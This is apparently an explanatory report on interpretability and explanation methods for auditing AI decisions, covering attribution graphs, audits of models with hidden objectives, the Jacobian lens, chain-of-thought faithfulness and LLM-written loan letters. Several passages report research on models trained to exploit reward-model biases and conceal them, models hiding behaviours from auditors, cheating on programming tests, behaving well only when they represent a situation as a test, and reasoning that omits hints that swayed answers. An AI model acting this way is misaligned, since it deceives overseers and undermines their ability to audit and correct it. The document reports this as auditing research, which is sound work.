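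A person or another language model labels each latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and proposing a label such as "Texas". Any part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild has no label. Barez and colleagues list further faults, including latents that never activate, duplicate one another, or change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Two analysts studying the same model could therefore describe it in different terms.

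### From latents to a graph

A list of active latents does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing these steps, developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Language models of this kind alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLPs using latents. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original. On test prompts, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time.

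To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They add "error nodes" that contain whatever the transcoder got wrong, and copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Because these corrections force the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. The number on the arrow from node *s* to node *t* is

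*A* = *aₛ* × *w*

where *aₛ* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a latent add up to its total input. This is the same bookkeeping that feature attribution applies to a model's inputs and output, carried out at every intermediate step.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the least important parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher then manually groups latents with related meanings to make a diagram that people can follow.

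### How a model got from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify Texas and then recall its capital.

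The graph showed "Dallas" latents activating "Texas" latents, which combined with latents for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" latents | "Texas" latents weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
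| Suppress the "say a capital" latents | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with the "California" latents from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The third test is the most convincing because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why inserting California produces its capital. But the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A report of only the two-step route would describe a real mechanism but omit another.

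Some interventions are weaker evidence for the graph than they appear. The technique holds the earlier layers at their altered values, so certain effects on other latents match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and they state that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest omission is attention, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. In one case, the model's written reasoning worked backwards from an answer that the user had suggested, and the graph could not explain why the model relied on the suggestion.

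### The search for a hidden objective

An auditor usually doesn't know which behaviour to trace. A 2025 study by Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a problem deliberately hidden in a language model. According to a summary by Lindsey and colleagues, Marks's team began by training the model on invented documents about biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

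Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases. It then began to exploit others that it had only seen described in text, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of getting high scores from reward models. The training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so asking the model about its aims would not reveal them.

Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This shows that a hidden objective can be discovered, but with only four teams and one failure, we cannot tell how much the outcome depended on access rather than on skill or luck. The training data would have been an unusually good source of clues here, because some of the documents described the biases explicitly. A company that gives a model a harmful objective by accident may have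 no document that describes it.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model to see what they could learn from its weights. One latent that responded to the invented study of reward models was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversation format. Training had evidently linked the biases to the model's role as an assistant.

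They suppressed this and related latents to check that these had an effect. The probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After answering a question about law schools, the model originally went on to recommend calling the police in 42% of responses and voting in 56%. Suppressing the latents reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The result for a one-word question about soup was less clear. The answer changed from "chocolate" to "vegetables", but the graph showed that most of the influence towards "chocolate" came through other routes, which training had created directly.

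These tests are good evidence that the latents helped cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have found it this way, because Lindsey and colleagues already knew what the model had learned.

### Does looking inside help an auditor?

Sheshadri and colleagues addressed this with a larger experiment. They took 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests or always agreeing with users. They also trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as successful if any of them was right.

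| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but the auditor must be able to control the raw text that the model continues, which a chat window does not allow. A regulator who asks for query access should therefore specify what kind.

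The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the more robust training against confessing. The honesty adjustment often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, with one exception. On one model, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in eight with an autoencoder, whose latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. With forced openings, however, it found the same bias in 15 runs. In another case, the latents pointed almost directly to a model's habit of cheating on programming tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed it.

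The experiment may understate how useful the tools are, because the agent was a fairly small model and a skilled human might make better use of the same evidence. It may also overstate their usefulness, because the hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear internal traces. The experiment therefore does not show how useful such tools would be to experts examining a commercial model, but it does show that access to the weights does not guarantee a better audit.

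### Reading words from a model's activations

A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, avoids some of the difficulty of labelling latents by translating activations into words from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

For each layer, they measure how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over a thousand texts to get a matrix *J*. Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the role that the activations play in one particular sentence. For new activations *x*, the lens then calculates

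scores = *U* · norm(*Jx*)

where "norm" rescales the numbers and *U* is the model's own last step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring words describe what the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

The words the lens produces often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read search results that contained hidden instructions from an attacker, the lens showed that the model had internally flagged the instructions. In the model with the hidden objective, the lens produced "reward" and "bias", and in another model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick".

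In some safety tests, the lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model was representing the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed new harmful tendencies. A company could therefore report honestly that its model behaved well in every test, even though the good behaviour depended partly on the model representing them as tests. Queries alone could hardly establish this dependence, because the investigator has to change the model's representations without changing the prompt.

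The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable for about the first third of the layers. It also shows only a limited part of the model's processing. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked this part, a model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning. The lens might therefore never reveal a bias that works as automatically as grammar.

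Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that outsiders can use the technique, but it does not test the more striking results.

### When several circuits fit

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. Anyone who presents a circuit as *the* explanation of a refusal assumes that no other circuit would reproduce that refusal equally well.

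A small change to network A shows how this can fail. Suppose it has two copies of the unit that detects both problems, each with a weight of 15:

score = 20 + 10*m* + 10*h* + 15*a₁* + 15*a₂*

The four scores are the same as before. Without the second copy, an applicant with both problems would score 55, still above the limit of 50, and nobody else's score would change. A circuit with either copy alone therefore reproduces every decision the lender makes. An investigator who switches off one copy at a time would find neither copy necessary for the refusal. The score falls to 40 only when both are switched off.

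Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem systematically. They trained very small networks on simple logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also found several incompatible accounts of what the neurons in a single circuit were computing.

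The researchers got the same result when they worked in the opposite direction. They wrote down candidate algorithms, then searched for neurons that matched each step, including under intervention. More than one algorithm got a perfect score, and the same algorithm could match several different sets of neurons.

Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a large language model, so the experiments do not show how many rival explanations a commercial model has. But a larger network has far more possible circuits, so the problem is unlikely to disappear. Passing the standard tests cannot prove that an explanation is the only one.

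One possible response is to stop requiring that an explanation be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or allow people to change it. The statement "suppressing both copies would reverse this refusal" meets this standard, and it remains true however many other circuits exist. The finding that replacing Texas with California makes the model answer "Sacramento" also meets the standard.

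This reply works for claims about what a tested intervention does. It does not help a company prove that a factor such as race had no influence on a decision. Even if a search finds a circuit that does not use race, a second circuit that does may contribute to the same result.

### Following an input through a concept

The earlier methods can establish whether a lender's model responds to postcode. Intervening on the model's activations can also test whether postcode affects the output through an internal representation of race.

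Suppose a model's risk score for an applicant rises by 12 points when an investigator changes only the postcode. To find a direction in the model's activations that tracks race, she needs a sample of applicants whose race is known. Once she has found it, she changes the postcode again but holds the activations along that direction at their original value. If the score now rises by only 3 points, the other 9 depended on that direction.

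That would give a regulator reason to look closely, but the label needs checking because the direction might track average neighbourhood income as well as race. Lindsey and colleagues give a harmless example of this problem. One of their "Texas" latents responds to texts about the law and government of Texas, but only part of that meaning matters when the model is identifying a capital. A lender would have an incentive to choose the label "neighbourhood stability" over "race", so the regulator should see the examples a label is based on as well as the label. The remaining 3 points could also reflect race, because the model might carry that information by another route.

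A counterfactual explanation is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan, because it can identify a change she is able to make, such as correcting her payment record. She can't act on a mechanistic finding that suppressing a latent in the lender's model would have changed the decision.

### Tracing a concept back to its training data

Identifying concepts inside a model can also make training data attribution more useful. Influence functions usually start from one output, so they may favour training examples that share its wording. But a complaint that a model is generally malicious is about a broader pattern than one output.

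Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a concept instead. They take a direction *v* in the activations, such as one that represents malicious behaviour, and measure how strongly the activations *x* for a given text point along it:

*c* = *v*ᵀ*x*

They then estimate how each training example affected *c*. In the formula for influence functions, this means replacing the gradient of the output with the gradient of *c*. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

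In one example, a model gave violent advice to someone who asked about revenge, and its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which is closer to what someone investigating the answer would want to find.

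Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. They used two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and four fine-tuning datasets, half of each made up of bad examples such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Another language model rated the retrained models' answers as less malicious. Across these datasets, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions and took about the same amount of computation.

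They also tested a shortcut that ignores gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. The shortcut was also used to select 5% of a real dataset of conversations. Training on that 5% taught the model to follow instructions as well as training on the full set did, and increased malicious answers much less. But the shortcut sometimes failed completely when the bad examples did not resemble the behaviour they caused, as with faulty solutions to maths problems that made a model more malicious in general. It measures resemblance and does not estimate how the model would behave if it had been trained without a given example.

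A developer could use either version to clean up its data. Someone who wants to hold the developer responsible for particular documents should ask for the retraining results and for evidence that the direction *v* represents the behaviour in the complaint. If *v* represents something else, the method will trace the wrong concept, even if the tracing itself is accurate.

Like any other test of the model alone, these methods cannot show how the developer collected those documents.

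### The cost of one explanation

Drawing a graph requires a trained transcoder, and training one takes considerable effort and computing power. Lindsey and colleagues report that, once this is done, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours when the method works, although checking it takes longer. At an hour and a half each, tracing 10,000 outputs would take 15,000 hours. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a serious incident than to giving every person a reason for the decision made about them.

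Transcoders and graphs also require the model's weights, so the developer of a closed commercial model may end up doing the analysis itself. It would then choose the prompts, group the latents and write the labels.

### Internal evidence before a regulator or court

It is unclear whether any regulator or court has accepted a mechanistic analysis as evidence. The main legal duties to explain decisions do not require one, and as the Court of Justice reads the GDPR, a detailed description of every step would not be an adequate explanation. A company cannot meet its duty to an applicant by sending her an attribution graph, though a regulator could still find such an analysis useful in an investigation.

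In court, the opposing party would need enough material to repeat the analysis, including the exact version of the model, the transcoder, the texts behind each label, and the interventions with their results. It should also ask for the analyses that failed. If the method works for a quarter of prompts, a company that traces 40 harmful outputs might get ten clear graphs, and showing the court only those ten would make the model look much better understood than it is.

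A failure to find a problem deserves little weight. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a very significant likelihood that their method would miss an important computation, and say that finding nothing would only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. Finding a problem can provide much stronger evidence, especially when it leads to a test that doesn't depend on the internal analysis. For example, if the latents suggest that a model urges people to call the police whenever they mention the law, an investigator can ask it a hundred legal questions and count how often it does so, and the court can rely on that count even if it doesn't accept the graph.

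## When an explanation misleads its reader

A company that shows a court only its clearest attribution graphs can mislead the court without making any false statements. The simpler explanations that lenders send to applicants can also mislead. Whoever chose the explanation may benefit from the impression it gives. If a language model wrote the explanation, it may have left out or invented a reason. Readers may also trust even an accurate explanation more than they should.

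### Choosing among true explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, because the customer may use it to challenge the refusal.

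Their argument rests on how much choice the bank has. Attribution methods and reference populations can give conflicting results, as earlier sections explained, and Bordt and colleagues measured how far the conflicts go on standard datasets:

- They applied four methods to the same model and the same person. One method gave a large share to the first of 12 features, while another ranked the ninth feature highest.
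- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person.
- On data about diabetes, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions. Yet their attributions could differ for a person about whom they agreed.
- On data about breast cancer, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one variable. A random forest with a similar error rate had none.

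The last two results mean that a lender can influence its explanations through its choice of model, even if a regulator has prescribed the explanation method.

Suppose a lender has five defensible methods and four defensible references, giving 20 possible explanations for one refusal. If a short credit history ranks first in 15 of them and missed payments in the other five, the lender can send one of the five. Every number in it would be correct, but the applicant would not know about the other 19. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that researchers have also used explanations in published studies to make biased models appear fair.

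A lender can end up with a convenient explanation without intending to deceive anyone. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, cites research showing that data scientists have no reliable way to choose between explanation methods that give conflicting results, and tend to favour those that match their intuition. A developer who expects income to matter may therefore settle on the method that ranks income first. O'Shaughnessy also describes a conflict of interest when only developers use explanations. They then produce the evidence, judge it and decide what to do about it, which makes them both actor and forum in Bovens's terms.

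Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings, but this is too strong for counterfactuals. A lender that picks one of 100 true counterfactuals can hide an embarrassing one, but the applicant still learns of a change that would have reversed the decision. The conclusion is more convincing when a lender claims to have given *the* reason for a refusal, or offers an explanation as proof that it did not discriminate.

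### Why checking afterwards is hard

A consumer group might try to expose misleading explanations by comparing many of them with the lender's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take.

In their setup, an explanation is a simple rule plus a region around the applicant where the rule should match the lender's model. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, but cannot submit test cases. An explanation counts as bad if its rule disagrees with the lender's model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations.

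To check one applicant's explanation directly, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, a sample of 100,000 will contain on average only 0.1 people from it. Pooling weak evidence from many regions does not remove the difficulty. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let ε be the larger of the two errors that the auditor is willing to tolerate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases *n* satisfies

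*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε))

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small ε, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region about doubles that number.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In an invented dataset with *d* features, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a straight-line rule within a ball either fails for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

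Real lending data may not resemble nested spheres, and the general theorem concerns the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that when data has few features, some rules cover enough people for the rules to be checked. Their result does not apply to SHAP because SHAP values do not come with a region or a rule. But a person who gets an explanation based on hundreds of features has little reason to expect that other customers could verify it by pooling their letters.

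An auditor who can query the model has a much easier task, because she can create cases in the region a rule covers instead of waiting for real applicants to fall into it. If the rule fails for 5% of the cases in that region, 59 random test cases from it will include at least one failure 95% of the time, however rare such applicants are. She still has to know the region and generate realistic cases.

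Bordt and colleagues go further and advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly, on reference data she chooses. That is good advice when she already suspects something specific. Otherwise an attribution may still help her find something to test, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts, but she should run the method herself.

A regulator can also require lenders to register their explanation method, settings and reference data before they make any decisions, and can then rerun the method on a sample of cases. This would stop a lender from choosing a different method for each applicant, but the lender could still register a method it knows gives flattering explanations. The regulator should therefore choose the method or ask for results from a second one. Independent queries are still necessary because the choice of model also affects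 the explanation.

### Testing a language model's account of itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. Factors that this text omits can influence the answer, even though the text reads like a record of how the model reached it.

To test whether a model's explanation is misleading, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

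In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In a related experiment, models given further training that rewarded results came to exploit hints more often, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

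Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size. The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer earlier | 35.5% |
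| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so these figures do not show that models have become more honest since 2025. The overall rate also depended on the judging method: it was 69.7% when another language model decided whether each text acknowledged the hint, and 82.6% under a second procedure that combined keywords with three other models. A company that advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore publish the hints and the judging rules with it.

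A user who sees only the final answer may learn much less than one who also sees the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender or public agency that uses such a model would have to keep the reasoning as well as the answer, because the reasoning could be an investigator's only written evidence of what influenced the answer.

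### Cues that arrive by another route

Language models increasingly work as agents that search files and read emails before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are as open about what they find in those sources as about what a user tells them.

In one scenario, the question concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives evidence of someone's political leaning, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returns. Sometimes the evidence is a plain summary of the preference, and sometimes the model has to infer the preference from raw material such as emails or a browsing history. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt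 the answer to it, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the evidence.

They calculated how often models adopted the preference without recording that decision:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

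The 15 models have public weights and range from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. All of them recorded the decision less often when a tool supplied the cue than when the user did. The gap was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. They also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. The models could usually read the cues. When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of them to identify the preference, each was right more than 80% of the time.

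Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Instructing them to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap for seven models, but sometimes only because the models became less open about the user's own message.

An agent helping a loan officer might find an email in which a manager calls the applicant "not our kind of customer". The Gema results suggest that the agent's reasoning might not record the email's influence, although the experiment did not involve lending. An investigator should rerun the case without the email instead of relying on the agent's account. Neither this experiment nor Young's covered the closed commercial models of 2026, so the rates may not apply to them.

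### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A short text cannot mention everything that affects a large network, so leaving out the hint does not prove the rest of the reasoning is false.

Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the cue test and replaced all of it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in one the rate reached 60%. A different test, which makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps, gave higher rates for some models. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through the reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

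Sampling more explanations sometimes revealed the omitted hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and the extra attempts hardly helped with two other kinds of hint.

The objection is right about what "unfaithful" means, but it does little to help someone who gets only one explanation. If a hint appears in only 13% of a model's explanations, there is about an 89% chance that it appears at least once in 16 independent attempts. An applicant who receives just one of those explanations will probably not read about the hint. If the hint decided her case, an explanation that omits it misleads her, even if every step it includes contributed to the decision.

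### Turning attributions into letters

A lender can also ask a language model to explain another model's decision. Applicants can do little with a table of SHAP values, and people without technical training tend to prefer a written account. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) examines what can go wrong when language models write these accounts.

In one study, researchers trained scoring models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and selected 100 people from each dataset who would receive an unfavourable decision. Five language models then wrote explanations from each person's details, the averages for successful applicants and the three largest SHAP values. The scoring models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age or race. To test whether these attributes affected the explanations, the researchers gave the language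 models the real attribute in one version, a swapped one in another and none in a third.

Some explanations written by language models contained plausible but false statements. Certain feature values triggered these errors, and social groups in which those values were more common received less accurate explanations. When the models had access to the protected attribute, they also explained less to groups with a history of discrimination or a stereotype of worse outcomes, or described those groups more negatively. A lender whose scoring model ignores sex could therefore still send women worse explanations.

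When the lender compares the applicant with someone who has neither missed payments nor a short credit history, each of these two factors gets 25 points. Suppose a language model turns this into "We refused you mainly because your missed payments show that you cannot manage your money." The two shares are equal, so "mainly" is false, and the data contain nothing about why she missed the payments. The sentence is easier to read than the table but harder to contest, because it mixes a fact from her file with an invented judgement about her.

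Van den Bulck and colleagues found that a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, while withholding protected attributes removed most of the other differences. Neither was enough alone. They recommend auditing the letters separately from the scoring model and the SHAP values. A lender should also compare every factual statement with the numbers before sending a letter. One with only a few possible reasons for refusal can avoid the problem by writing a fixed sentence for each.

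### Testing explanations by their predictions

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually implies what the model would do if something changed, and anyone who can query the model can check that. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that uses AI agents to run such checks. The procedure samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

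In one case, a language model misdescribed the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. This result matched the prediction from the explanation that the names had misled the model.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that interpret a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. Another AI agent read a conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output changed the agent's answers, but the cases where it helped were offset by cases where it misled the agent or left out important information. An explanation can therefore change a reader's answers without making them more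 accurate, although the experiment tested only AI agents and does not show how well human experts would do.

An auditor can test a letter explaining a loan refusal by changing the applicant's data and checking whether the model's decision matches what a reader would expect from the letter. Suppose the letter cites only missed payments, but the model would approve the applicant if either the missed payments or the short credit history were removed. The letter passes the test when the missed payments are removed, but fails when only the short credit history is removed, because a reader would still expect a refusal. A lender that ran only the first check could report a perfect score. The auditor should therefore choose the changes and disclose them only after the lender has written its explanation.

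### Trust and the decision to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, gives these average ratings on seven-point scales:

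| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Explaining how the AI worked lowered participants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for explaining the recommendation. But a general description of the system does little to help a litigant judge whether the court decided her case correctly. The researchers attribute much of the gain in trust to participants feeling that the court respected them.

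The ratings measure how much participants trusted the court's process, not whether it deserved that trust. Participants were also imagining a case, and people who stand to lose a home or a benefit may react differently. Evidence from real cases is scarce. A review for the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in a UK justice setting affected the people whose cases went through them.

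Fewer appeals would be welcome if explanations helped people recognise correct decisions. But appeals also correct errors, one of the benefits of contesting a decision that *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* identifies. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, of which 100 are wrong:

| Situation | Appeals | Wrong decisions that reach review |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: 60% of everyone appeals | 600 | 60 |
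| Reassuring explanation: 45% of everyone appeals | 450 | 45 |
| Informative explanation: 80% of those with a wrong decision and 30% of the others appeal | 350 | 80 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, but only the informative one exposes more errors. To tell them apart, researchers have to include some decisions they know to be wrong in an experiment and compare how often people challenge wrong decisions and correct ones. The Dublin ratings of trust and intention to appeal are not enough to make this distinction.

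Sometimes even a careful reader cannot tell from an explanation that a model is faulty. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses, with 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A patient or doctor who saw only the explanation could easily have trusted a model that had learned nothing useful.

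A letter can reduce misplaced trust by stating what the lender has checked and what remains uncertain. General warnings that a factor "may" have mattered would not help, and the Dutch draft guidelines object to such wording. The lender could write to the applicant: "We tested two changes. You would have got the loan without the missed payments, and also with a longer credit history. We have not checked whether the missed payments on your record are really yours. If they are not, you can ask us to correct the record and decide again." The applicant would then know which statements to rely on and which one to check before deciding whether to appeal.

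## Targeted explanation or fuller disclosure

A careful letter can show a loan applicant which changes would have got her the loan, but because it describes one decision, it can't show whether the lender refuses women more often than men with the same record. To find that out, somebody has to query the model about many people or look at the data behind it. Wider access lets people answer more questions, but it also exposes more about past borrowers and the lender's business.

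| Disclosure | What people can learn | Main harms |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for one decision | What counted in this case and what would have changed it | The lender can pick a convenient reason, and the letter may expose the applicant's data if others see it |
| Query access | How the model treats any case the tester can construct, including the same person with a different sex or age | Outsiders can copy the model, look for traces of training records, or search for ways to game it |
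| Weights and training data for a vetted auditor | What the model computes, whom the data include and whom they leave out | A leak would expose trade secrets and many people's records |
| Publication | Anyone can repeat the auditor's work and dispute it | The same harms, with no way to undo them |

The level of disclosure matters a great deal for a model with hundreds of features, but hardly at all for the lender's two-feature model, since anyone who can make four queries could publish all four of its scores.

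### The case for saying less

Most people cannot use a complete description of a model. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used 500 decision trees to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Each tree contained up to nine questions, so a recipient given the whole model would have had up to 4,500 questions to read. When journalists appealed to get the model file, the chair of the hearing asked whether the city could send it to her as a PDF, according to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). This is a reason to give recipients something else, but it does not justify keeping the file from everyone, because a lawyer or consumer group could hire someone to analyse it.

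Explanations also take time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. Some laws assign liability without requiring an explanation. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay if its badly designed product injures someone, whatever its reasons for the design. Legislators could treat some automated decisions the same way, so that the injured person would not have to show how the model worked.

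### What explanations reveal about people

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an explanation reveals that a record was in the training data. They trained neural networks on six datasets and measured how well an attacker could tell training records from others. Half the records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

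Gradient explanations revealed whether a record was in the training data for two datasets with many features, one about shopping (600 features) and one about hospital stays (6,170). The attacks did no better than guessing on census data and diabetes patients' records, which have far fewer features, or on images. The difference probably depends on how closely the networks had fitted their training data. The hospital network classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, while the census network was 85% accurate on both. Training tends to push a network's decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples have less effect and their gradients are smaller.

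In a smaller test, attacks on LIME explanations did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues see this as only partly good news, because LIME queries the model on unrealistic cases and may not reflect how much the model has memorised.

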